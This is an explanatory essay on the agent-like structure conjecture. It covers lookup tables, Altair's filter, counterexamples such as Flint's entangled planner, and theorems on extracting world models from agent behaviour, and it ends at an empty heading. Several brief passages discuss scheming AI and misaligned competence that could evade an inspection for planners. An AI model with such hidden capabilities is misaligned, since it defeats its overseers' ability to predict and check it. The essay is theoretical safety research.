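# What a refutation of the agent-like structure conjecture would imply for alignment

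## The conjecture and the question its failure would raise

According to the agent-like structure conjecture, a system that reliably steers the world toward particular outcomes, even when its surroundings change, very probably contains a model of the world and a process that uses the model to search for plans. The idea comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety in which researchers look for a mathematical account of what agents are. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

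The conjecture matters for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what their developers and users want, because many arguments about dangerous AI start from a system's internal structure. Altair (2024) observes in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that these arguments tend to begin with a description of a kind of model, such as one that schemes, followed by an informal estimate of how likely training is to produce it. But developers can measure what a system does far more easily than how it works inside. If the conjecture held, a system's behavior would provide information about its structure. Dovetail, the research group behind Altair's formalization, describes the hope in its short page *Agent structure problem* of using external behavior alone to bound how agentic a system is.

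### Behavior and structure

Bubblesort and quicksort are two programs that put a list of numbers in order. Bubblesort goes through the list, swaps any two neighbors that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until no swaps are needed. Quicksort picks one number, moves the smaller numbers to its left and the larger ones to its right, then does the same to each group. Both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and they produce the same output for every other list too. A record of inputs and outputs therefore could not distinguish them, though their running times might.

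Dovetail uses this pair in *Behavior versus structure* to separate two things that ordinary talk about AI runs together. The behavior of a system is its actions as a function of its observations, and a function, in mathematics, is nothing more than a set of input-output pairs. Its structure is the mechanism that produces the pairs. Infinitely many algorithms compute any given computable function, and properties such as program length and running time belong to the algorithms. (On this view x + x and 2x are one function, even if a machine that adds and a machine that doubles have different parts.)

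The mechanism behind a system's outputs matters because two systems that agree on every tested input may disagree on others. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, imagines two AI systems with equal scores in the environment that trained them. One has learned to compute the best response to each input, and the other has stored a list of responses. They respond differently to an input missing from the list, and only someone who knew how they worked could have predicted this. Dovetail makes the stronger claim that agent structure is what makes a system dangerous, since a system that has it will also behave like an agent in untested situations. The sorting programs don't support that claim, but they do show that the distinction between computing and storing responses is real.

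### The parts of an agent

Altair uses "policy" to mean any rule that turns a history of observations into actions, whatever its internal structure, so a policy may or may not be an agent. A policy shows agent-like behavior if it reliably steers the world toward a narrow set of outcomes across many different environments. Agent-like structure concerns how the policy works internally. Altair's working hypothesis is that this structure has three parts: a world model, a search or planning process that queries the model, and a representation of the agent's values.

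In a driverless taxi, for example, the map with current traffic is a world model, meaning information inside the system from which one can predict the consequences of actions. The route finder is a search process, a part that takes in a problem or goal and returns a plan or solution. The destination and a preference for short journeys stand in for the values. A search process need not list and score every option. A good route finder ignores whole districts that lie in the wrong direction, but it is still searching in the sense used here.

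### From a question to a proposed theorem

*Agent-Structure Problem*, an index page on LessWrong, where most of this discussion took place, dates the first of the three main statements of the problem to August 2019. In that statement, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. An obvious possible counterexample is a lookup table, a policy that lists an action for every possible history and computes nothing else. A large enough table could match any agent's behavior over a limited time, yet it contains neither a model nor a search.

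Garrabrant did not accept the table as a direct counterexample, because something had to fill it in, and perhaps only an agent-like process could have done so. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to lie in the program itself, in the program's causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. The last option covers the case where a short program prints every possible table, since picking out a competent one might take an agent's work. Similarly, an insect that responds to a certain stimulus with a fixed routine might owe its competence to natural selection, and Garrabrant wanted his notion of architecture to be wide enough to include evolution.

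Garrabrant's question was whether some set of definitions would make the claim true, useful and faithful to the original idea, and he mostly expected that none would. Defining agent-like behavior as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the claim true, but it would then have no content.

The second statement is stricter about where the structure has to be. In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise version of a theorem that John Wentworth was trying to prove, with a proof, or else a disproof plus a proof of some well-motivated weaker claim. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth then explained what he would accept. The premise is that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of the states they could be in. (Wentworth added "robustly" after a reader pointed out that it was missing.) The conclusion is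 that the system very likely has an internal world model and search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system grows larger or optimizes harder.

Wentworth uses "internal" in a strict sense. His search process is a module that takes in a goal, drawn from a fairly broad range of possible goals, and outputs a plan. This input and output summarize all its interactions with the rest of the system. He describes the module's boundary as a Markov blanket, which means that once you know what crosses the boundary, observing the outside gives no further information about the inside. Because the blanket is statistical, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in someone's brain does not break it, as the flip carries no information. The world model is also a module, although Wentworth is less sure what its interface looks like. It probably takes in observations and answers queries from the search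 process, and the goal probably refers to things that the model represents. In the taxi, an engineer could then change the destination without redrawing the map.

This rules out some well-known theorems as solutions. Coherence theorems, for example, show that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximized expected utility. Wentworth gives such results no credit, because "as if" describes behavior. He also asks for a mathematical framework rich enough to describe the everyday world, with its hidden facts and enormous number of possible states. He requires more of a disproof than of a proof.

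### Altair's filter

Altair, who led a team of six on the problem at AI Safety Camp in early 2024, turned it into a question about what survives a selection. In his setting a policy and an environment take turns. The environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and emits an action, the environment changes in response, and the cycle begins again. Take a class of policies and a class of environments, run every policy π in every environment for t steps, and give each policy a single score, perf(π, t), for how well it did over all of them. Then throw out every policy that scores below some threshold r:

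POL(t, r) = { π : perf(π, t) ≥ r }

Whether the survivors have agent structure depends heavily on the environments. Suppose they are all mazes without loops, and the score records whether the policy ever reaches the end. The rule "stay against the left wall" then gets a perfect score, though it needs no map, makes no plan, and would be useless in an open field. Because policies like this can survive in a narrow class of environments, Altair wants a class diverse enough that no single trick works in all of them.

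Diversity does not remove the lookup table so easily. For any policy that performs well over t steps there could be a table that copies it row by row. What gives the table away is its size. If each observation is a single bit, a table for up to 10 steps has 2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 rows, and a table for up to 100 steps has about 2.5 × 10³⁰. For chess, the textbook figure in Alex's Notes, an online set of study notes, is 10¹⁵⁰ entries, against fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms in the known universe. Altair accordingly adds a cap n on description length, the length of the program that specifies the policy:

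POL(t, r, n) = { π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }

A short policy that performs as well as the table must exploit some regularity in the table's entries, and the hope is that this regularity will look like an agent.

Harwood calculated when a cap on program length rules out a lookup table. A program that computes a function stays the same length however many inputs it is tested on, while a table grows with every input-output pair. Even with the best possible compression, a table of 1,000 pairs in which no input or output repeats takes up about 2,000 × log₂ 2,000, or roughly 21,900 bits. If a shorter program answers all 1,000 correctly, it is not a lookup table. It might still be almost anything else, and Harwood calls the result a "very weak" selection theorem, meaning one that infers a system's structure from the fact that it passed some selection. One commenter objected that the distinction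 between table and algorithm is seldom informative because nearly all real programs mix calculation with stored entries, and Harwood agreed that they do.

Altair mentions another way to exclude the table, and a later post from Dovetail's research fellowship, *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, carries it out for a simple case. A score in one finite environment can't exclude the table, because a big enough table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible score. But if the environment keeps growing, the table eventually runs out of rows and falls back on some default action. From then on, its score grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes that action. So any policy whose score grows faster than that of every such one-action policy is not a table. The proof treats policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their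 input one symbol at a time. It shows that the automaton of a more robust policy must contain at least two separate loops, each of which sends infinitely many inputs to the same action. The post describes these loops as "a long way" from agent structure.

With the filter in place, Altair can say what a theorem might look like. Let struct(π) be the degree of agent structure in a policy, from 0 (perhaps a lookup table) to 1 (an ideal agent). The desired result is a guarantee that every surviving policy has

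struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

where δ is the gap between the policy's performance and the ideal. Altair uses this gap in place of the raw threshold r because only finitely many action sequences fit into t steps, so a threshold that rose forever would end by eliminating every policy. The cap n needs care too: if it is smaller than the length of an ideal agent, there may be nothing competent left to examine.

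If ε is always 1, the guarantee is true but useless. Ideally, ε would shrink toward zero as the policies run longer and come closer to ideal performance. (Altair writes the limit with δ going to infinity, but he defines δ as a gap, so it should go to zero.) The variable t counts steps of interaction and does not limit how much a policy computes within a step, so a short but impractically slow program can pass the filter.

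Altair says this is "still not a conjecture". He has said what kind of object perf, len and struct are but has not defined them, and without definitions there is no statement to prove or disprove. Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair thinks some version of the idea is likely true, but he allows that a whole set of policies could perform perfectly in the limit and have no agent structure at all. He would find a proof that such policies exist "equally exciting", because either answer would leave researchers less confused about agents.

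The three statements can also disagree about a single case, such as a chip onto which an engineer has copied a huge table of good moves computed by a planning program. The chip is not a counterexample to Garrabrant's statement, because its history includes a planner. It does count against Wentworth's statement, which concerns what is inside the system, because the chip contains neither a model nor a search. In Altair's setting, the answer depends on n, because a tight enough cap would exclude the chip regardless of its structure.

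### Two readings of a refutation

Dovetail thinks a refutation of the conjecture would be good news. Systems could then perform reliably well across a wide range of environments without having agent structure, and Dovetail infers that such systems would be less dangerous. Understanding them formally might give society the confidence to build them. It might also reduce the "alignment tax", the extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one, and with it the economic pressure to build the dangerous kind.

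The rival reading focuses on the outcomes a system produces. If competence does not require a world model and a search process, then perhaps misaligned competence, skilled behavior that leads to outcomes a system's developers or users did not want, does not require them either. Someone who inspected such a system for a planner or a stored goal would find neither, and might wrongly pass it as safe. Harwood cares about agent structure because knowing that a program has it helps one predict what the program will do in domains where nobody has seen it perform. On this reading, a refutation would mean that some highly capable systems could not be predicted this way.

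## What would count as a refutation

Both readings assume that the conjecture can be refuted, but Wentworth's terms make that hard. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, he holds that a disproof has to meet a stricter standard than a proof. Either one requires choosing a mathematical framework for the system and its environment, then making the vague parts of the claim precise. A proof only has to work in one framework that plausibly applies to the real world, while a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks.

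### Why a disproof is harder than a proof

Wentworth expects attempted disproofs to rely on Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can determine for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every computable function has the property or none does. Someone might model the system and its environment as arbitrary programs, then apply the theorem. This would not change Wentworth's mind, since real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. The conjecture would also have to be phrased in a particular way for the theorem to apply. Even then, the conjecture is about what is usually true, and most competent programs could contain a planner even if no algorithm could check every program for one.

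A disproof can also fail to matter because the environment it assumes is too general. Wentworth compares this mistake to a "proof" that learning is impossible. Suppose a learner must discover a rule that assigns yes or no to each combination of answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. There are 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and if the rule could be anything, the learner could see the results for half of them and still know nothing about the other half. People learn rules from far fewer examples because the rules they encounter are not arbitrary. Wentworth therefore asks that a disproof hold in environments with the regularities of the real one, such as physical laws that are the same everywhere and information that travels at a finite speed.

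His model for a successful refutation is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel constructed a statement that one formal system for arithmetic could neither prove nor refute. Essentially the same construction works for any other consistent system that can express enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, so switching to another such system doesn't avoid the result. A disproof of the conjecture would need a comparable construction that, given any reasonable definitions of steering, world model and search, produces many competent systems that lack the structure.

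Part of this asymmetry is logical. Wentworth, like Garrabrant before him, asks whether some good formal version of the idea is true, so a refutation has to show that every such version is false. But the asymmetry can also protect the conjecture from evidence. Alex Flint asked in the comments whether one system that steers the world without a model or planning would be enough to refute it. Wentworth answered that it "could be sufficient in principle", but that he wouldn't be surprised to look at such a system and conclude that the problem description had left something out. He also allows a solution to add conditions and leaves a judge to decide, with reasons, whether a condition is too restrictive. If every counterexample led to another condition, the conjecture could end up covering only systems that people already knew to be planners.

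A reasonable test for a new condition is whether one can state it without mentioning models or search, and whether the AI systems people worry about still meet it. "Robustly" seems to pass, but a requirement that the system revise its plans would fail because it assumes the theorem's conclusion.

The higher bar therefore seems fair for a mathematical prize. For alignment, though, a result far weaker than the disproof Wentworth asks for could mean that a developer can no longer infer structure from behavior. She needs the conjecture to hold for the system she is building, and a theorem from a framework that doesn't fit that system wouldn't help her.

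### Four results that people might call a refutation

An isolated counterexample is a single competent system without agent-like structure, found or built under special conditions. A lookup table for a tiny domain is the easiest to build. Harwood notes in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* that the table may be the shorter program if a system has to respond to only a few inputs and the program for the function is long. A cap on program length would then favor the table. Such a case shows that competence does not strictly require agent-like structure, but the conjecture would survive because it claims only that the structure is very likely.

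A system is entangled if it both models and plans, but nobody can separate the two into distinct parts. Entanglement would be evidence against Wentworth's version of the conjecture, which requires modules with clean boundaries, and would refute it if it were common. It would not refute the looser claim that competent systems predict and plan.

In a displacement case, the modeling and search happen outside the system, in its training, its designer or the program around it. An example is the chip that stores moves a planner has already worked out. Such a case counts against Wentworth's version of the conjecture but not Garrabrant's.

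A general refutation would be a result that realistic selection for competence usually yields systems with no agent-like structure. Only this would mean that competent systems mostly do without modeling and planning of their own. (Even then Garrabrant's version might survive, if the selection itself counted as a search.)

### The bomb, the pathogen and the exploit

Wentworth asked Flint whether he had a counterexample in mind, "a thermometer, perhaps?" Flint offered several, but he called them naive and did not think they ruled the conjecture out. They are useful mainly because the replies to them show where the conjecture's conditions matter.

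A nuclear bomb reliably changes everything around it, whatever was there before. Flint doubted that this met the premise, because the wreckage could end up in an enormous number of arrangements rather than a small share of the possible ones. Adam Jermyn, another commenter on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, objected that the bomb works by brute force and does the same thing in every environment, so perhaps a theorem should require actions that are specific to the starting situation. That condition would also rule out a black hole, which someone else had proposed as a counterexample because it steers far-away matter into a small set of states and is mostly vacuum inside.

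The Touchette-Lloyd theorem, the subject of *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, makes Jermyn's distinction exact. A blind policy acts without any information about the state of its environment. Let ΔH be the reduction in uncertainty about the environment that a policy achieves, measured in bits, and let I(X;A) be the information that its actions A carry about the state X. Then

ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind policy) + I(X;A)

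Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a policy can press the switch or leave it alone. A policy that can't observe the lamp leaves its state as uncertain as before. A policy that observes the lamp first can always leave it off, which removes one bit of uncertainty and requires one bit of information. The bomb acts without observing its surroundings, so its effects are no evidence that it has any information about them. Reliably turning the lamp off does require information, but a light sensor can provide it, and a sensor is neither a world model nor a search process.

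Two of Flint's other cases fail in a different way. A pathogen loose in a large population steers people toward coughing, and a computer that someone has set up to run a prepared exploit can take over many other machines, yet neither the pathogen nor the computer models anything or plans. Jermyn answered that the steering isn't robust. Immune systems adapt and people develop vaccines. The exploit works until someone fixes the flaw, whereas an agent could go and look for another. (A pathogen that evolves is harder to dismiss, but then the interesting system is the evolution.)

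A refutation depends on how much robustness the conjecture requires. Thane Ruthenis suggested imagining a thermostat that could hold a room at a set temperature even while a hostile civilization tried to cool it. Such a device would have to predict interference and counteract it, which an ordinary thermostat doesn't do. Ruthenis added that simple rules would also be enough for a system with little exposure to the rest of the world. But he would call any internal process that let a system predict and counteract interference a world model "by definition", which comes close to making half of the conjecture true by stipulation.

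The robustness reply is a fair defense of the conjecture, but a case that falls outside the conjecture can still be an alignment problem. A prepared exploit can do a great deal of damage before anyone fixes the flaw.

Eigil Rischel gave another answer to the exploit, based on prior probability, or how likely something is before one looks. He argued that hardly any of a computer's possible initial states contain a working exploit and the means to run it. The only way to make such a state likely is to include the programmer, who has a world model. Flint replied that the programmer is also improbable by the same reasoning. Hardly any arrangement of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms is a person programming a computer, and an exploit is much simpler than a person, so chance alone would produce the exploit more often.

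Each of them is right about the distribution he has in mind. Simple things are more common than complicated ones among random arrangements of matter, but a working exploit on a real computer nearly always has a programmer behind it. So "very likely" has no definite meaning until we specify a population of systems, and for alignment the relevant population is the systems that training and engineering produce. Under that choice, the exploit is a case of displacement, because the programmer did the planning.

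### Evolution and the retrained robots

Displacement is harder to locate when there is no designer. Flint imagined an animal species that spreads from one place and changes each environment it colonizes. If the system is the whole line of generations, and individual animals are something like its messages, this looks like slow but fairly robust steering. Jermyn found this case more confusing than the others. DNA that fits the world is a sort of model, and mating choices are a sort of very short-sighted planning. But the claim that "natural selection has a world model and planning process" needs so many caveats that he suspected these might not be the right concepts.

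Flint then replaced evolution with a computer that deploys robots. The robots follow simple policies, such as going to a place and collecting a resource, and by assumption they have no world model and do no planning. Each day the computer finds the robots that did best the day before and deploys more like them. If this arrangement contains a world model and a planner, they are spread across the computer, the robots and the world.

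This would improve very slowly, so Flint described a faster version. The computer collects video from the robots and uses it to train a predictor that maps any robot policy to its likely results. It then searches for policies with good predicted results and trains the next day's robots to follow them. The predictor is a world model and the search is a planning process, though the robots in the field can be as simple as before. An inspector who took apart one robot from either version would correctly conclude that it had no agent-like structure, but would learn very little about what the robots were going to do next month.

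The two versions give the conjecture some support, since the explicit model and search were introduced to speed up a process that had no clear model or search. Flint, more cautiously, suspects that explicit search over an explicit model is only one way to organize information for action, and that human engineers happen to have settled on it. He also pointed out that the structure doesn't guarantee the behavior. If he ran a very general modeling and planning program on his own computer and connected it to real sensors and motors, it would be too slow to do anything interesting.

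### Planning without a stored world model

The strongest challenge in the comments is a construction, also Flint's, that concerns the inside of the system. Start with an agent that forms an explicit world model and then explicitly searches for a plan. Suppose that both jobs are some kind of gradient descent, which improves something by many small steps in whatever direction helps most. Flint claims that one can then build a second agent that steers the world just as well and never forms an explicit world model. It begins with any plan at all and repeats three steps:

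1. Sample N world models, each a candidate account of what the world is like.
2. Score each candidate by how good a model it is.
3. Adjust the plan a little in the direction that each candidate favors, giving more weight to the candidates with better scores.

In symbols, if p is the plan, wᵢ a sampled model, m(wᵢ) its score, V(p, wᵢ) how well the plan would do if that model were true, and η a small step size, one round is

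p ← p + η · Σᵢ m(wᵢ) · ∇ₚV(p, wᵢ)

where ∇ₚV is the direction of change in the plan that raises V fastest.

Suppose the plan is how many minutes to allow for a drive to the station. In one candidate model, the roads are clear and the drive takes 20 minutes. In the other, traffic is heavy and the drive takes 40. The evidence gives them weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Each model pulls the plan toward its own figure, in proportion to its weight and its distance from the plan (this corresponds to penalizing squared error). If the plan starts at 30, the clear-roads model pulls it down by 10 × 3/4 = 7.5 and the heavy-traffic model pulls it up by 10 × 1/4 = 2.5, for a net pull of 5 downward. If the plan moves by half the net pull at each step, it goes to 27.5, then 26.25, and eventually settles at 25.

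An agent that first worked out the odds, stored them, and then looked for the best plan would also arrive at 25. But in the second agent, the only thing that has to carry over from one round to the next is the number of minutes. The odds of three to one in favor of clear roads are not a stored belief that anyone could look up. Flint expects the general case to work the same way, because on average the weighted steps point in the direction that an agent with a stored set of beliefs would choose. (If a problem has many plans that are only locally best, either agent could get stuck at one of them.)

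Flint says that, given only the machine code, it might be very hard to tell the world model from the planning. A commenter, Q Home, asked whether the program must still do its modeling separately to find good models. In the three steps as written, it largely does, because scoring the candidates is a separate step that someone with readable source code could point to. Flint suspects he could mix modeling and planning further, until nobody could objectively say that the program was forming a world model, but he didn't show how.

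So the construction is a case of partial entanglement. The program still predicts what would happen under each plan and uses those predictions to improve the plan, but no single part of it holds the agent's overall picture of the world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, prove that in a simple class of environments an optimal policy conveys an exact amount of information about its environment. That amount does not depend on how the policy works inside, so the result does not show whether the information is kept in one place.

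Tor Økland Barstad raised the related possibility that a powerful optimizer might convert its task into a more abstract problem, as can often be done, and search for a solution there. A delivery company's program could turn a city into a bare list of distances, find the shortest tour, and translate the answer back into streets. The program would be searching, but not in anything that resembles a model of the city. Whether this violates the conjecture depends on how far the list of distances counts as a world model.

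Flint concedes that his second agent will generally need more computation than the first. If only one sampled model in a million fits the evidence, the second agent must draw about a million samples for each useful one, in every round, whereas the first can find a good model once and keep it. Flint leaves open whether the most computationally efficient version must separate modeling from planning, and says a proof of this would be very interesting.

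If efficiency requires separation, then selection for efficiency would tend to produce the modules that Wentworth describes, and tangled agents would be curiosities. If it doesn't, Wentworth's version of the conjecture has a serious problem. Flint's argument pairs each separated agent of the right type with a tangled one that reaches the same plan, given unlimited time. If the tangled agents were all distinct programs, each about as long as its separated partner, then a count that ignored computing time would find at least as many tangled agents as separated ones, and the share of separated agents could not approach 1. Altair's filter, which ignores computing time within a step, would let both kinds through.

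### Outcomes short of a refutation

Altair mentions in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that the conjecture could also be true in a weaker form than he hopes. His guarantee of at least 1 − ε agent structure is useful only if ε shrinks toward zero. That limit involves two variables, running time and the gap from ideal performance, so it can depend on the path along which they approach their limits.

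An invented formula shows how this could happen. Let t be the number of steps and δ the average shortfall per step, and suppose ε = tδ / (1 + tδ). In a run of 1,000 steps with a shortfall of 0.00001, ε is about 0.01, and every surviving policy is almost entirely agent-like. With a shortfall of 0.01 over the same run, ε is about 0.91, and the guarantee is close to worthless. ε goes to 0 as the shortfall shrinks over a run of fixed length, but goes to 1 as the run lengthens with a fixed shortfall. If the shortfall shrinks in proportion as the run grows, ε stays the same. Altair allows that the guarantee might hold only as running time grows, or only as performance improves. A developer would then need to know which of these limits her training resembled before she could infer anything from a good score.

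His list of possible theorems also includes "Agent structure is formally undecidable." He doesn't elaborate, but the natural reading is that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every policy, whether it has agent structure. This would rule out a universal detector, but the conjecture could still be true, for the same reason that Rice's theorem doesn't refute it. There could also still be reliable detectors for a limited class of systems, such as neural networks of one design, just as programmers know that most of their own programs eventually stop even though no algorithm can decide this for every program.

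### What each result could support

Nobody has a general refutation. The closest claim is probably *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a 2026 post whose author thinks that current large language models are capable without apparent agent structure. But even this author wonders whether the training process supplies the optimization, which would make this a case of displacement. A general refutation also looks doubtful. According to *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a system that matches situations to stored responses fails wherever it can't interpolate a good response from a fairly small pool of examples, and real systems have limited memory and training data. A general refutation would need a system that performs well under these conditions by some means other than planning.

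The results also differ in what they would undermine. *Defining agents*, from Dovetail's research pages, gives one reason to want a test for agents, which is that it would probably involve finding where a system represents its world model and values. That could help with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and with "retargeting the search", giving a system's search process a new goal. Entanglement would threaten this approach even though the system would still plan as much as ever. Dovetail's optimistic inference that competent systems without agent structure are less dangerous applies only to systems with no agent structure at all, so neither entanglement nor displacement can support it for a deployed system as a whole.

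| Result | What it would establish | The most it could support about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated counterexample | Competence does not strictly require agent-like structure | Good performance alone does not prove that a planner is present. How often training produces such systems stays open. |
| Entanglement | A system can model and plan without separate parts for each | Developers cannot count on finding a world model or goal that they can read or replace. The system may plan as well as any other. |
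| Displacement | The modeling and search can lie in the training, the designer or the surrounding program | A component may be no agent by itself. Any judgment of safety has to cover the whole arrangement. |
| General refutation | Realistic selection for competence usually yields systems with no agent-like structure | Arguments that assume an internal planner with a goal do not apply to most such systems. Whether those systems bring about the outcomes people want stays open. |

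## What a refutation could not remove: knowledge of the environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its setting, if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of long goals, an outsider can work out from its choices how the environment behaves. This limits how capable a system can be while knowing little about the world, and so how far one can take a similar idea that Brooks, a roboticist, defended in 1991. He proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior could come from sensing and acting in a loop without any learned representation of the surroundings. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, so it would survive any refutation of the conjecture.

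### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. P_ss'(a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s'. These probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The environment is "communicating", meaning that for any two states, some sequence of actions can lead from the first to the second.

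The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that maps the history so far and a goal to an action. A simple goal is for the environment to be in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. Composite goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

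For every goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible policy's probability of success. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time. In the theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities with a known limit on their error.

### How a choice reveals a probability

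Suppose a robot works near a sticky drawer that opens on 30% of pulls. An examiner who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot first commits to one by pressing a green or red button, then pulls the drawer ten times. The drawer must open at most k times if the robot pressed green, and more than k times if it pressed red.

When k is 2, "more than k" has a 62% chance and "at most k" has 38%. When k is 3, "more than k" has a 35% chance and "at most k" has 65%. An optimal robot therefore presses red for every k up to 2 and green from 3 onward. The switch comes at the median number of openings, so the examiner estimates the probability as 3/10.

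An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate δ limits how far off the switch can be. With δ = 0.5, it may choose an alternative only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. With δ = 0.1, it must still switch at 3.

The robot must choose before the first pull, so it can't take Brooks's advice and watch what the drawer does. It can always return to the drawer and has no deadline, so the rest of the room doesn't affect the odds. The examiner can recover the whole transition function by asking the same kind of question about every state, action and outcome.

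Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the recovered model satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.25 at n = 10, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. At n = 1,001, which corresponds to 500 trials, it is about 0.024. (Each trial adds two subgoals, and the opening action adds one more.) Long goals matter more here than a high success rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, still reveals the probability to within about 0.07 at n = 1,001.

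The bound is weaker for rare events. If P = 0.001, with δ = 0.1 and n = 1,001, the permitted error is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability. The theorem therefore allows a competent agent to be unaware of a one-in-a-thousand accident.

### Tests of the extraction

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents for each amount of training, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The average error was 0.171 for the least-trained agents with goals of depth up to 10, and 0.031 for the best-trained agents with goals of depth up to 600.

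Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's worst-case bound gave no useful limit on the error. The average error still fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. This suggests that the extraction doesn't require an agent to be competent at every goal, at least in a small environment.

However, the agents in this experiment had explicit world models and planned with them. The result shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone. It isn't evidence that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

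*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides some evidence on that question. It extracts a world model from the Q-values of agents trained without an explicit model to control a simulated arm. Q-values are estimates of the future reward from each action. The agents had trained only on reaching positions, but a new policy trained inside the extracted model was close to optimal at reaching particular joint angles and velocities as well as positions. Across networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's performance and the error in its extracted model was −0.98. This extraction is easier than the one in the theorem because Q-values contain more information than the choice of action alone.

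### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an optimal "myopic" agent, whose goals all concern the state immediately after its first action, doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

An optimal myopic agent choosing between two buttons that might turn on a lamp at the next step has to know which button is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%, so an observer learns which button is more likely to work but not either probability. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, and the agent's policy is compatible with any value of a given transition probability from 0 to 1.

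The conjecture is about competence across many environments, while this theorem is about an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. For a single goal, the relevant result is Harwood, Faustino and Altair's exact calculation, which *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* explains informally. In almost every environment, each state has one right action, and an optimal policy must pick it. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy therefore contains 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, of information about the environment. A full description of the environment would take infinitely many bits, because the probabilities are real numbers.

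Richens and Everitt had already proved in 2024 that, in many environments, an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment, because transition probabilities alone don't generally show which of two simultaneous variables affects the other. The 2024 theorem is closer to the conjecture's premise, but it too concerns what an agent has learned and doesn't establish how the agent is organized.

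### Randomness, hidden states and uneven skill

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents that see the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions under certain conditions.

If an agent may choose at random, its failure rate must be below 1/2. An agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best chance of success, but we could learn nothing about the environment from its choices. When the failure rate is below 1/2, the error still shrinks as 1/√n, though the bound is looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 500 trials, the bound is about 0.032, compared with 0.024 for a deterministic agent.

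The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The either-or goals don't require skillful movement, because an agent that acts at random will eventually return to the drawer and pull it as many times as necessary. Only its first choice requires knowledge. To choose the right button in complete darkness, the robot would still need to know how often the drawer opens, even though it might then achieve the goal without finding out that it had.

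This depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred to the agent's observations, and every state looked the same to it, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities. The proof also assumes that succeeding slowly is as good as succeeding quickly, and Cifuentes warns that a time penalty might make the result false. Real tasks usually have deadlines, so the extension is less general than its title suggests.

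In the same paper, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. The examiner can set a goal that the agent meets with either one success or a run of s failures. If the chance of success is 0.1, then 21 failures in a row have a probability of 0.109 and 22 have a probability of 0.098, so an optimal agent prefers the failures up to s = 21 and the single success from s = 22. With two-alternative goals like these, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original bound.

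A more serious difficulty is that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider deterministic agents that respond only to the current state. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, it can't stay below any fixed failure rate short of 1 on all goals of every depth. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on those goals, then for δ < 0.5 the error for that transition is at most

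1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.09 at n = 10, much better than 0.25. But the second term does not shrink as goals get longer, so at n = 1,001 the bound is about 0.032, slightly worse than the original. The published procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can only certify an agent's knowledge of facts the examiner already knows. Lu and colleagues say that outside the certified transitions, any model built from the agent's behavior will differ nontrivially from the real environment. An agent's knowledge may therefore be accurate where its tasks require it and poor elsewhere.

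### Why Wentworth gives behavioral results no credit

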